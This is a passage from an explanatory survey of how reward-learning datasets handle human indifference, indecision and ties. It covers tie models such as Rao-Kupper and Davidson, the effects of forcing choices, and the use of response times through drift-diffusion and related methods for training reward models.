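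The first annotator's choices fit indifference between A+ and B, with A ranked below both. The second annotator's choices fit indecisiveness, with A+ ranked above A and B unranked against either. If she were indifferent between B and each version of A, she would have to be indifferent between the two versions, but she always chooses A+ over A.

Experimentation produces a different pattern. Suppose a person takes the best available answer 90 percent of the time and the second best otherwise. She sometimes chooses her third-ranked answer when only one other is available, but never when all three are. An undecided person would sometimes choose that answer from all three if she preferred neither of the others to it.

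The criteria for indifference and indecisiveness depend only on whether a choice ever happens, not how often. Someone who chooses A over B 99 percent of the time can satisfy the indifference criterion, although Ok and Tserenjigmid find it more plausible that she prefers A and sometimes makes a mistake. They therefore treat their criteria as necessary but not sufficient for each motive, and do not try to model mistakes.

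This matters for reward learning because the Bradley-Terry formula never gives a probability of exactly zero. An annotator whose choices follow it satisfies the indifference criterion for any set of answers, as if she valued them all equally. She also satisfies the experimentation criterion, which implies that she prefers whichever answer she chooses more than half the time. The same choice rates therefore support two incompatible conclusions about what she values. Real data also can't establish that a probability is zero, since even if she never chooses A in 100 comparisons, her chance of choosing it could still be as high as 3 percent.

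### Paying to leave it to chance

Jianying Qiu and Qiyan Ong proposed a test based on what people will pay to randomise. An indifferent person values A, B and a coin flip between them equally, so she should not pay for the coin flip. Someone who does pay is not indifferent. The test doesn't require an improved version of either option and can work with a single question.

In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, 29 percent of students paid a token for a coin flip at least once, and in the third experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, 56 of the 221 people did. Exact indifference therefore cannot explain every choice to randomise.

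But someone who pays for the coin may not be undecided. She may want to hedge, or to avoid responsibility for the outcome. Some purchases may also be errors, since 4 percent of Agranov and Ortoleva's students paid to flip a coin between a lottery and one that was never better. Refusing to pay is even less informative, because an undecided person may see no benefit in leaving the choice to chance and would then look the same as an indifferent one.

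### Choosing more than one option

*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) recovers ties and indecision together by asking each person many related questions. Students saw 50 menus made from six pairs of £10 gift cards and could select several pairs from each menu. One group had to select at least one pair, while the other could put off choosing at a small cost.

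At the end, a computer drew one of the menus at random, and the student received a pair of cards from it. If she had selected some but not all of the pairs, she chose one to keep, with a bonus of £2.40 if she had selected it earlier and £1.20 if she had not. If she had selected every pair, the experimenter gave her one at random with the full bonus. She therefore had a reason not to select every pair unless she would accept any of them.

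Gerasimou compared each student's selections with three decision rules:

| Rule | What the student selects | How ties differ from indecision |
|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation | All the best options in a complete ranking | There is no indecision |
| Undominated choice | Every option that nothing available beats | By how the options compare with others |
| Dominant choice | Options at least as good as everything else available, or nothing if there are none | She selects both options if they are tied, and puts off choosing if she is undecided |

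For each rule, a computer searched for the ranking that came closest to the student's 50 decisions. It gave partial credit for overlap, so a decision counted as half right if the ranking predicted that she would select two pairs and she selected only one of them. A rule explained a student well if her decisions differed from its predictions by no more than 10 percent. Such a close fit was unlikely to arise by chance. In a simpler test of utility maximisation alone, a good fit allowed at most five of the 50 decisions to conflict with the ranking, while simulated students who selected at random had at least 25 conflicts.

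Gerasimou (2026), the later data release under the same title, reports that the rules explained about 55 percent of students well. Utility maximisation fitted 33 percent of all students best, and the two rules with incomplete rankings fitted another 22 percent best. In the earlier analysis, nearly 80 percent of the well-explained students had at least one tie. Nearly two thirds of those with incomplete rankings also showed the predicted difference between ties and indecision.

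This is the most direct evidence that both states exist and that choices can reveal them. But the interpretation depends on the rule a person follows, because selecting two options indicates a tie under dominant choice but may indicate indecision under undominated choice. A student who expected to change her mind could also select extra pairs to protect her bonus. Gerasimou looked for signs that students systematically wanted to keep their options open and found no clear ones. The remaining 45 percent of students fitted none of the rules closely, so the method could not reliably classify them.

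Students who could put off choosing were also more consistent in the choices they did make. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) had found the same when people could choose only one option at a time. Forcing undecided people to choose may therefore create some of the inconsistency that researchers count as noise.

### Memory, learning and fatigue

Annotators who remember their first answers and repeat them make noise look lower than it is. Suppose annotators err 20 percent of the time, but on half of the repeats they copy their earlier answer. The contradiction rate then falls from 32 to 16 percent, and fitting the true-and-error model gives an error rate of 9 percent. Researchers can space the repeats widely and mix them with other questions, as all three teams did, but annotators may still remember a distinctive answer.

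More time between repeats gives people more opportunity to change their minds. Dohmen and Gerasimou showed the 15 menus in the same order in the first and last rounds to measure learning. The share of people whose choices fitted a ranking without ties rose from 34 percent in the first round to 57.5 percent in the last, even though they had received no feedback or new information. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also found some evidence that people learn their own preferences in this way.

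Learning can make a settled preference look like indifference. Someone who chooses lottery L in the first round and M in the next four has a clear preference by the end, but L and M count as tied if all five rounds are merged. Agranov and Ortoleva argue that learning cannot explain their results, since most students were still switching late in the experiment. The two findings are compatible, because the choices of more than 40 percent of Dohmen and Gerasimou's subjects still did not fit such a ranking in the last round.

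The order of the answers can help detect learning. If people's preferences are stable and they err at random, they should switch from A to B as often as from B to A. If 20 percent of people switch from A to B and only 10 percent switch from B to A, something has changed, such as their tastes or their understanding of the question. If equal numbers of people learn in opposite directions, the two rates will still match.

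Dohmen and Gerasimou found that people's answers became more consistent in later rounds, although fatigue should have the opposite effect. The number of people who chose a lottery that was clearly worse than the alternative fell from 21 in the first round to nine in the last. However, each participant made only 75 decisions, and nobody could leave within the first hour, so they gained little by rushing. An annotator who earns a fixed sum per comparison gains more by rushing, and may work for many hours. To detect fatigue, a company could include comparisons with an obvious winner throughout the day. If an annotator starts to get those wrong in the afternoon, her other reversals that afternoon are poor evidence that she is indifferent.

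## Letting people say that neither option is better

The simplest way to find out whether annotators see a difference between two answers is to let them report a tie. Saravanan and colleagues proved that a tie option, if people use it faithfully, adds information that no number of forced choices can provide. How much it adds in practice depends on what people mean when they report a tie.

### Differences too small to notice

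Standard random utility models don't allow ties. The random part of each option's utility varies continuously, so the chance that two options have exactly equal total utility is zero. In these models, even an indifferent annotator always gets a faint impression that one answer is better.

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, instead assumed that people ignore differences below some threshold. He imagined a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and a row of 401 cups that goes from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and would accept either, but she still prefers the first cup to the last.

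If every tie meant equal value, each cup would be worth as much as the next, so she would have no preference between the first and the last. At least some of the 400 ties must therefore be between cups that differ in value to her. In a semiorder, a person prefers A to B only if u(A) − u(B) exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 1, she would call answers worth 0 and 0.6 tied, and answers worth 0.6 and 1.2 tied, but prefer the answer worth 1.2 to the one worth 0.

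This could happen to a company that adds one sentence at a time to its mortgage answer. Annotators might call each version as good as the one before, yet all prefer the original to the final version. The company would find out only by comparing versions many sentences apart.

### Two formulas for ties

A semiorder has a band of ties but no noise, so a person with fixed values and a fixed threshold would give the same reply every time. In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper put a similar threshold into the Bradley-Terry model. They reasoned that a judge whose perception is not sharp enough to detect a small difference cannot express a real preference. In their model, an annotator's impression of the gap fluctuates, and she reports a preference only when the impression exceeds a threshold, α. If g is the utility gap, u(A) − u(B), and ν is e^α, then

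P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + νe^(−g))

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + νe^g)

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. With ν = 1 there is no threshold, and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula.

Roger Davidson (not the Davidson who worked with Marschak) proposed an alternative in 1970. He wanted to keep Luce's axiom that the odds of choosing A over B equal the ratio of their strengths, which the Rao-Kupper model violates. He also wanted the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the chances of the two preferences, that is, the square root of their product. These requirements give

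P(A over B) = e^(g/2) / (e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2) + 2ν)

P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2) + 2ν)

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set ν to 3 in the Rao-Kupper model and to 1 in Davidson's, so that equally good answers tie half the time in both. Suppose A is better by 1.10, a gap that would give it 75 percent of the votes under the Bradley-Terry formula. The table shows the replies that each model predicts, and the gap that a company would estimate if it fitted an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to them:

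| Model | Prefer A | Tie | Prefer B | Estimated gap if a tie counts as half a vote for each | Estimated gap if the company drops ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 0.85 | 1.61 |
| Davidson | 40.2% | 46.4% | 13.4% | 0.55 | 1.10 |

Dropping the ties gives the right gap if Davidson's model is true and a gap almost 50 percent too large if the Rao-Kupper model is true. Splitting the ties makes the gap too small in both cases. The company cannot tell which model is right from replies to one pair, because g and ν can be adjusted to make either formula match any three percentages. It would need replies to many pairs with the same threshold.

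### Ties between lines of different lengths

Researchers can rarely check whether two options are worth the same to someone who calls them tied. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, avoided this problem by paying people according to the length of the line they chose. On each trial, a subject could look at two lines, one at a time and as often as she liked, before choosing one. The longer line was always 240 pixels, about 11 centimetres, and paid $10 if the computer picked that trial for payment. The other line was 1 to 30 pixels shorter and paid 33 cents less for each pixel of difference.

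The 113 subjects judged 12 pairs of lines ten times each. In five of the ten trials they had to pick a line, and in the other five they could instead let the computer flip a coin. Duffy and Smith told them that one line was always longer. There were 565 trials of each kind for each pair, and these are the results for five of the pairs:

| Difference in length | Forced choice: chose longer line | Tie allowed: chose longer line | Tie allowed: chose tie | Tie allowed: chose shorter line |
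|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 281 | 259 | 105 | 201 |
| 5 pixels | 391 | 340 | 84 | 141 |
| 11 pixels | 481 | 440 | 61 | 64 |
| 20 pixels | 545 | 522 | 34 | 9 |
| 30 pixels | 557 | 547 | 12 | 6 |

On the hardest pair, forced choices were right 49.7 percent of the time, no better than chance. Yet when subjects could report a tie, they did so in only 105 of 565 trials, or 19 percent. This figure greatly understates how often people could not tell the lines apart, because people report a tie only when they realise that they cannot tell. Some subjects probably thought one line was longer, but were wrong about as often as they were right.

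Subjects were also inconsistent in reporting ties. Only one subject called the hardest pair tied all five times. Across all pairs, there were 518 cases in which a subject called a pair tied at least once, and the subject did so every time in only three of them. Twenty-one subjects never reported a tie. Ties were also about two percentage points more common when the longer line was on the right.

The subjects knew that one line always paid more, so a tie in this experiment could not mean that the lines were worth the same. Subjects who reported a tie were uncertain, or perhaps had decided not to look any harder. A difference of one pixel was worth 33 cents, but subjects were paid for only one of the 60 trials that allowed ties, so getting it right was worth about half a cent on average. Duffy and Smith accept that some subjects may have been able to distinguish the lines but chose not to.

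When an annotator calls two answers to a mortgage question equally good, her reply is better evidence of what she noticed than of what she values. She may value the answers equally, but she may also have missed the mistake in one of them or decided that finding the difference was not worth her time.

### How reward learning has treated ties

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early and influential RLHF paper, trained simulated robots and game-playing agents from people's comparisons of short video clips. People could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and discarded the comparisons that people said they could not make.

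This is sensible if people use the two replies as intended, but the line experiment suggests that some will say "equal" when they cannot see a difference. If annotators who cannot check the mortgage figures call the two answers equally good, their labels push the reward gap towards zero, and the reward model learns that correct figures don't matter. If they say "cannot tell", the company loses the labels but does not train on a false tie.

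Later datasets mostly stopped letting people say that neither answer was better. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, note that this choice is uncommon in human preference data because an indifferent reply seems to convey nothing useful. Developers often discard near-ties as well. According to Chen and colleagues, when Meta trained Llama 3 on preference data, it used only pairs in which one answer was "better" or "significantly better" and threw out pairs of similar answers.

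Buyl and colleagues also show why a single tie button would be hard to interpret. They had the language model GPT-4o judge pairs of answers from two safety datasets by each of 21 principles, such as being helpful or avoiding harm. In 15 to 20 percent of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. In other pairs, no principle favoured either answer. An annotator might press the same button in both situations, although only the first involves a trade-off.

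### What a model learns if it never sees a tie

If ties are discarded, a model sees only clear winners and may learn false preferences between equally good answers. Chen and colleagues tested this with DPO on machine translation. For each sentence, they generated 32 translations and scored them with an automatic quality metric. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair.

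A model trained only on clear pairs gave most tied pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1. With β = 0.1, its reward gaps on new tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, larger than its average gap of 8.2 on clear pairs. When Chen and colleagues trained on both kinds of pair with the Rao-Kupper formula, the standard deviation on ties fell to 1.3, against an average gap of 2.9 on clear pairs. The new model also correctly classified 73 percent of pairs as ties or clear preferences, up from 60 percent.

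The effect of adding tied pairs depends on the training formula. Adding them to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation marked as the winner, made translations worse. With the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula, translations were as good as those from training on clear pairs alone, and the trained model stayed closer to the original. However, these ties came from an automatic score, so the experiment shows that a model can learn from roughly correct ties, but not that the ties people report are roughly correct.

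### How forcing a choice shrinks the gap

If annotators would call some pairs tied but have to choose, their guesses dilute everyone else's preferences. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out the effect under the Rao-Kupper model, assuming that people who see a tie choose at random. If the true gap is g, an ordinary reward model with unlimited data learns

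g + ln[(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−g)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−g))]

The second term always pulls the gap towards zero, by at most ln((1 + ν²)/(2ν)), which is 0.51 when ν = 3. With that ν and a true gap of 1.10, the learned gap is 0.85, the same as when the company splits reported ties evenly.

This shrinkage never changes which answer ranks higher but, like guessing, it can be worse in some subjects than in others. Suppose annotators notice any difference in style (ν = 1) but call equally good arithmetic answers tied 80 percent of the time (ν = 9). If the true gap is 1.10 in both subjects, the reward model learns a gap of 1.10 for style and 0.44 for arithmetic.

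The theorem depends on people guessing at random when they see a tie. If they instead follow a faint impression that is right more often than not, forcing them to choose recovers some real information. The line experiment allows a rough check. Across all 12 pairs, subjects picked the longer line in 5,167 forced trials and in 4,708 of the trials that allowed ties. The 459 additional correct choices equal about 55 percent of the 842 ties. Forced choices in place of those ties were thus right only slightly more often than coin flips, and the difference from 50 percent is within the margin of error.

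Liu and colleagues also propose a correction for datasets without ties, which removes the expected shrinkage during training. On HH-RLHF, it raised a small model's accuracy from 53.3 to 60.4 percent with ν = 5. In comparisons judged by two language models, a larger model trained with the correction beat ordinary DPO 56 and 54 percent of the time, respectively. But the researchers chose the value of ν that worked best, so the gains do not show that annotators have such a threshold.

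The researchers had no dataset in which people reported ties, so they asked two language models to find the ties in HH-RLHF. Llama 3 found 847 among more than 160,000 pairs, and Qwen2 found 3,553, about four times as many. This disagreement suggests that tie labels from language models are a poor substitute for asking annotators.

### From three replies to seven

In many datasets, people now rate how much better one answer is than the other, on a scale from "much better" for A to "much better" for B. *Beyond Binary Preferences* extends the Rao-Kupper idea to such scales. It replaces the single threshold in each direction with several, which divide the range of reward gaps into bands. A gap in the middle band predicts the reply "about equal", the next band out predicts "slightly better", and so on. Training fits the thresholds together with the rewards.

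Developers had previously set such boundaries by hand. Llama 2's developers, for example, required a larger reward gap for a "significantly better" answer and chose the size of the extra margin themselves. With learned thresholds, the model predicted people's exact reply on a seven-level scale for 29.7 percent of 448 new comparisons, and came within one level for 72.5 percent. When the researchers fitted thresholds to reward models that had already finished training, the best results were 16.1 percent for exact replies and 48.7 percent within one level.

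The new method also made fewer mistakes on RewardBench than a standard reward model, 282 against 433. When it was wrong, it scored the worse answer higher by 0.5 on average, compared with 3.8 for the standard model. Part of that drop may reflect smaller rewards overall, because the method penalises large thresholds, which also holds down the scale of the rewards. The lower number of mistakes is more convincing because it does not depend on scale.

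Learned thresholds can also adjust to annotators who use the scale differently. When the researchers shifted every label by one level, the average score on RewardBench barely changed. But the middle band includes both annotators who find the answers about equal and those who are unsure, so a finer preference scale does not separate indifference from doubt.

Replies next to the middle of the scale, such as "slightly better," may also reflect a lot of doubt. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them, and the other did not. Participants replied "about the same" in 148 of 821 comparisons. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again. They preferred the same answer 74 percent of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 59 percent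 of the time when they had called it slightly better.

The researchers responded by training only on the "much better" replies, which left 291 pairs. The evidence for this choice is weak, since only 29 of the repeated pairs had a "slightly better" reply, and a difference of this size could easily be chance. A person who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent, although she had barely changed her mind. A model with learned thresholds could have kept these replies and treated them as signs of a small gap between the options.

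### Questions with several right answers

Most tests of reward models contain only pairs in which one answer is better, so they cannot show whether a model arbitrarily scores some equally good answers above others. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts that have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model earns points for scoring every right answer above every wrong one. It earns more if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers.

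Suppose a reward model gives the right answers "red" and "green" scores of 3.0 and 2.6, and the wrong answer "brown" 1.0. It passes because the gap between the right answers, 0.4, is smaller than the gap between "green" and "brown", 1.6. If "green" scored 1.5, the model would still rank both right answers above "brown", but it would fail because the first gap would be 1.5 and the second only 0.5.

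In mid-2025, the reward model with the best overall result on the benchmark scored 81 out of 100 on these prompts, and the highest score among the leading models was 91. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model acting as a judge, scored 67. Even a reward model that passes can still reduce variety. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.4 between "red" and "green" multiplies the odds of writing "red" by about 55. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used the benchmark but left this part out because it did not fit a setting with one right answer and three wrong ones.

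### When people call two language models equal

Ties are common when people can report them freely. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of comparisons from LM Arena, 160,000 in all, in which users judged answers from two anonymous models. Between 30 and 40 percent were draws. Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as evidence that the two models are equally strong, so they move the models' ratings closer together.

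Tang and colleagues tested this by predicting the result of each comparison in order from the ratings so far. When they stopped updating the ratings after draws, predictions improved in nearly every case, even though draws were still among the results to predict. The gains were small, averaging 3 percent for the Elo system used in chess and about 1 percent or less for three others. Leaving out the same number of comparisons at random made no difference, so the improvement did not come from using less data.

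The gap between two models' ratings hardly affected how often they drew; the question mattered more. In a sample of 3,000 comparisons that GPT-4.1 had graded for difficulty and subjectivity, draws were 37 percent more likely for the easiest questions than for the rest, and 35 percent more likely for the most objective ones. For example, a strong model and a weak one will both say Paris when asked for the capital of France.

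Those users may have been right that the two answers were equally good, but a tie between two answers doesn't show that the models that wrote them are equally capable. A reward model that scores individual answers can still use the tie as evidence about those answers, as long as the user could judge them.

### Does a tie option make people lazy?

Developers have a practical reason to force a choice, since annotators who earn a fixed sum per comparison might click "tie" to avoid reading. Duffy and Smith's results only partly ease this concern. Subjects took about 6 percent longer to report a tie than to make a wrong choice, after allowing for differences between people and line pairs. Ties did not become more common during the session, although accuracy fell, possibly because people were tiring. But there were some signs that people with lower reasoning scores and people who were worse at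 judging lines reported more ties. So did more risk-averse people, perhaps because a coin flip felt safer than trusting their own judgment. Moreover, the subjects earned more by choosing well, which annotators usually do not.

However, forcing a choice does not make a lazy annotator read the answers. She can click A or B at random just as quickly, and the company cannot distinguish those votes from real preferences. If she clicks "tie" instead and the company counts it as half a vote for each answer, the average effect on the reward gap is the same, with less random variation.

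The tie option does harm if it leads people who would otherwise have read carefully to click "tie" without reading. Suppose 75 percent of careful annotators prefer A, and a fifth of all the annotators, whatever their preference, start doing this. If the company counts their ties as half votes, A's share falls to 70 percent and the estimated gap drops from 1.10 to 0.85. If it drops their ties, the gap stays at 1.10 but the company loses a fifth of its labels. With forced choices, people who cannot tell which option is better can shrink the gap just as much, and the company cannot identify and remove their votes.

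A tie option can also make the remaining choices more accurate. In the line experiment, 79 percent of choices were correct when people could declare a tie instead, compared with 76 percent when they had to choose.

Companies can remove most of the temptation by asking annotators who report a tie which answer they would pick if they had to. A tie then takes more clicks than a preference, so it no longer saves time. If an expert has established which answer is better for some of the pairs, companies can also use the follow-up to check whether annotators who see no difference choose at random, as Liu and colleagues assume, or still lean towards the better answer.

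## Using the time a choice takes

People usually take longer to choose between two options when they value them almost equally. Psychologists first found this pattern in judgements with a right answer, even simple ones such as which of two numbers is larger. It also holds for favourite colours, for gambles and for choices between money now and money later. The curve that relates choice time to the difference between the options is called the chronometric function. A company could record these times while annotators work, at almost no cost and without asking them extra questions.

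The pattern means that people spend the most time on the choices that matter least to them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain that people have to work out how far apart the options are, which takes longer when the difference is small. In the line experiment, subjects likewise took slightly longer to report a tie than to make a wrong choice.

### A test that works with any noise

In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use the chronometric function instead of the stronger assumptions about noise that choices alone would require. As before, the direction of an annotator's noisy impression of the utility gap determines what she chooses, and the size of that impression determines how fast she chooses. The researcher has to assume that larger impressions lead to faster choices, but doesn't have to assume how much faster.

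Suppose she chooses x with probability p, which is at least one half. Let F(x)(t) be the share of her choices of x that she makes within time t, and F(y)(t) the same share for y. She values x at least as much as y if, at all times t,

F(y)(t) ≤ p/(1 − p) · F(x)(t)

If the inequality is strict at some time, she strictly prefers x.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives an equivalent condition, that she chooses x at least as often as y within any time limit. Quick choices come from large impressions, so impressions favouring x by more than any given amount must be at least as common as impressions favouring y by more than that amount. Her average impression therefore cannot favour y, and since the noise averages zero, neither can her true preference.

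The condition protects the researcher from being misled by lopsided noise. Take the annotator who values B more but has an impression of +1 in 60 percent of comparisons and −4 in the rest. Suppose she takes a minute to choose when her impression has size 1 and 15 seconds when it has size 4. She then makes every choice of B within 20 seconds of starting the comparison, and no choice of A that quickly. At 20 seconds, with A as x, the left side of the condition is 1 and the right side is 1.5 × 0 = 0. The condition fails, so the researcher does not conclude that she prefers A, whereas someone who assumed symmetric noise would.

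The researcher cannot conclude that she prefers B either, because the condition can only support an option she chooses at least half the time. The condition would fail in the same way for an indifferent annotator with impressions of +2 and −3.

The condition also fails in the earlier example of the lottery and the certain payment. The person usually takes the payment, but on about a fifth of occasions the lottery seems better by a wider margin than the payment ever does, so her fastest choices are all for the lottery.

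When choices split evenly, p/(1 − p) is 1, so the condition only compares how quickly A and B are chosen. If the times for the two choices have the same distribution, the condition holds in both directions and the annotator must be indifferent. If the choices come from many people, the result applies only to their average utility. Two equally large groups with opposite preferences of the same strength would also produce an even split and matching times.

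Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if the noise is symmetric, the condition always holds for the preferred option, so researchers lose nothing by using it in that case. This remains true for common kinds of symmetric noise, such as logistic noise, if the times contain some independent noise of their own. The condition can also help when someone usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. It can hold strictly for at most two of these three majorities, so it may show which one is misleading. But all these inferences assume a chronometric function, and data on a single pair cannot contradict that assumption, because any combination of choices and times for one pair fits some version of the model.

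### Speed as a measure of strength

Response times can also rank two options that a person has compared with a third option but not with each other, even if the noise differs between pairs, as long as it is symmetric.

The measure is the (1 − p)/p percentile of the times she takes to choose x. With symmetric noise, her impression exceeds twice the true gap as often as it falls below zero, which happens with probability 1 − p. The choices she makes when it exceeds twice the gap are her fastest choices of x, and they make up a share (1 − p)/p of all her choices of x. The time at that percentile is therefore how long she takes when her impression is twice the true gap, and a shorter time means a larger gap.

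The annotator from earlier chooses A over C 88 percent of the time and B over C only 73 percent of the time, yet prefers B to A. The formula selects the 14th percentile of her times for A and the 37th for B. If an impression of size g takes her 60/g seconds, the true gaps of 1 for A and 2 for B give times of 30 and 15 seconds at those percentiles, and the shorter time correctly puts B ahead. Comparing average or median times would not be reliable.

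### The drift-diffusion model

Most methods that use response times in reward learning rely on a more specific theory, the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. In this model, a person comparing A and B gathers evidence over time. Her running total starts at zero and rises at an average rate of v, the utility gap, while noise pushes it up and down. She chooses A when the total reaches a threshold, a, and B when it reaches −a. The threshold is higher for careful people than for hasty ones.

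If the noise has a standard size of one unit, the model gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean time = (a/v) tanh(av)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. When v is zero, the mean time is a². The first formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward gap of 2av, so a reward model trained only on choices mixes up how much annotators care with how careful they are. These are the predictions for several annotators:

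| Annotator | v | a | Chooses A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty, with a clear preference | 1 | 0.1 | 55% | 0.01 |
| Careful, and nearly indifferent | 0.1 | 1 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Careful, with a clear preference | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Clicks without reading | 0 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.01 |
| Careful, and indifferent | 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Careful, but cannot check the figures | 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

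The first two annotators make the same choices, but the second takes a hundred times as long. Choices and times together determine both v and a. The choice rate gives the product of v and a, which is 0.1 for both annotators. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time gives v/a, which is 10 for the hasty annotator and 0.1 for the careful one.

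This solution depends on fixing the size of the noise. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, point out that dividing the drift, the threshold and the noise by the same number changes nothing a researcher can observe. Choice times can therefore separate a large gap from a high threshold, but they can't distinguish between two people if one cares ten times as much as the other and also has ten times the noise and ten times the threshold.

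The last two rows are a more serious problem for separating indifference from noise. An annotator who cannot check the mortgage figures gathers no evidence about them, so her total has no drift, however much she would care about the mistake if she saw it. She takes as long as an indifferent annotator and splits her choices the same way. Response times are more useful for identifying people who click without reading.

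### Training reward models on times

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, built the drift-diffusion model into reward-model training. If the threshold is 1 and each choice Y is coded as +1 or −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals the utility gap. The obvious way to fit the predicted gap r is to estimate the mean time t for each pair and then minimise (Y − rt)², but mean times are hard to estimate, and any error in t distorts r.

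They therefore start with a rough estimate of the gap, r₀, which can come from choices alone, and minimise

(Y − (T − t)r₀ − rt)²

where T is the time that the annotator actually took. The estimate t now appears twice with opposite signs, so an error in it largely cancels out as long as r₀ is close to the true gap.

Response times help most when preferences are strong. With a threshold of 1, gaps of 3 and 4 produce choice rates of 99.8 and 99.97 percent, which are very hard to tell apart. The mean response times, 0.33 and 0.25, differ much more. For repeated comparisons of a pair with a gap of 3, the error formulas imply that training on choices alone takes about 34 times as many comparisons to be as precise as training on both choices and response times. At a gap of 0.1, it takes less than 1 percent more. If the threshold is already known, response times therefore add almost nothing to the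 evidence on whether someone is exactly or only nearly indifferent.

All the experiments by Sawarni and colleagues used simulated choices and response times. The most realistic one used images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 examples from text-to-image models. An existing scoring model supplied the "true" rewards, and the drift-diffusion model generated choices and response times from them. The new method had a lower error than both training on choices alone and the simpler method that used response times. But the simulated people fit the method's assumptions exactly, so the gains may not carry over to real annotators.

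*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the same idea to reward models that adapt to a new type of person from examples in the prompt. Such a model cannot adapt correctly to every type from choices alone, but it can if it also has response times that follow a drift-diffusion model. This result assumes that annotators of the same type have identical reward functions and that everyone has the same known decision threshold.

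*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. It uses only the order of response times, and only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same annotator. If an annotator chose A over B in 12 seconds and C over D in 40, training encourages a larger reward gap between A and B than between C and D, with A and C still receiving the higher rewards. Grouping by annotator keeps slow annotators from distorting the results, because the method never compares their times with anyone else's. When a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

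With simulated times, the method matched Bradley-Terry training using 61 to 83 percent of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested it on real times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models, with four judgements for each pair. The real times did not help, possibly because the crowdworkers also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, which lengthened the recorded times.

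The method did work on MultiPref when it ranked comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed, scoring 3.0 points higher on RewardBench 2 than Bradley-Terry training. However, agreement does not measure how strongly each individual prefers one response. If annotators split into two camps with strong opposing preferences, the method will treat the preference as weak.

### Recovering the average from anonymous votes

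Response times could also help identify which answer people value more on average, which anonymous votes alone cannot do. In the earlier example where a tenth of people find B offensive, B wins the vote although A is better on average. If everyone follows the drift-diffusion model with a threshold of 0.5, the minority decides about five times as fast as the majority, so response times would indicate that the minority has more at stake.

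*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) turns this into a method that needs only one vote from each person. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues multiply each vote, +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on how long it took, and average the results. They prove that exactly one smooth weighting formula gives the correct average gap for every mixture of preferences. With a threshold of 1, a vote that took 0.25 units of time gets a weight of 3.0, one that took 0.5 gets 1.0, and one that took 1 gets 0.16.

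The formula requires the threshold, which the method estimates from how rare very quick votes are. If everyone has a high threshold, hardly anyone can vote very quickly.

In simulations, the error of the new method kept shrinking as votes accumulated, while the error of a Bradley-Terry model levelled off. Echenique and colleagues then used 13,793 real choices, and the time each took, from 98 people choosing between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They removed the names and tried to recover the average of the participants' individual preferences, which they had estimated separately from each person's choices. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match in direction, the new method reached about 0.998 and the Bradley-Terry model 0.993 to 0.994. The new method was therefore better with real times too, but both methods did well, and the preferences had only two components, money and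 delay, which makes the task much simpler than judging a page of mortgage advice.

### When a slow choice is not a close one

Annotators have to read the answers before they can compare them. Suppose an annotator spends 120 seconds reading two long answers and 5 seconds deciding between them. She later spends 20 seconds reading two short answers and 30 seconds deciding. The first comparison took 125 seconds and the second took 50, although the first was the easier choice.

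Sawarni and colleagues show that small errors in estimating reading time do little harm to their method, but they acknowledge that reading time in language tasks may depend on the text. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a reading time that is the same in every comparison. For longer answers, they suggest treating the extra difficulty as another feature of the pair. They leave open what to do when reading time varies at random or from person to person. Grouping comparisons by length may not be enough, since Kaufmann and colleagues tried this on MultiPref and response times still did not help.

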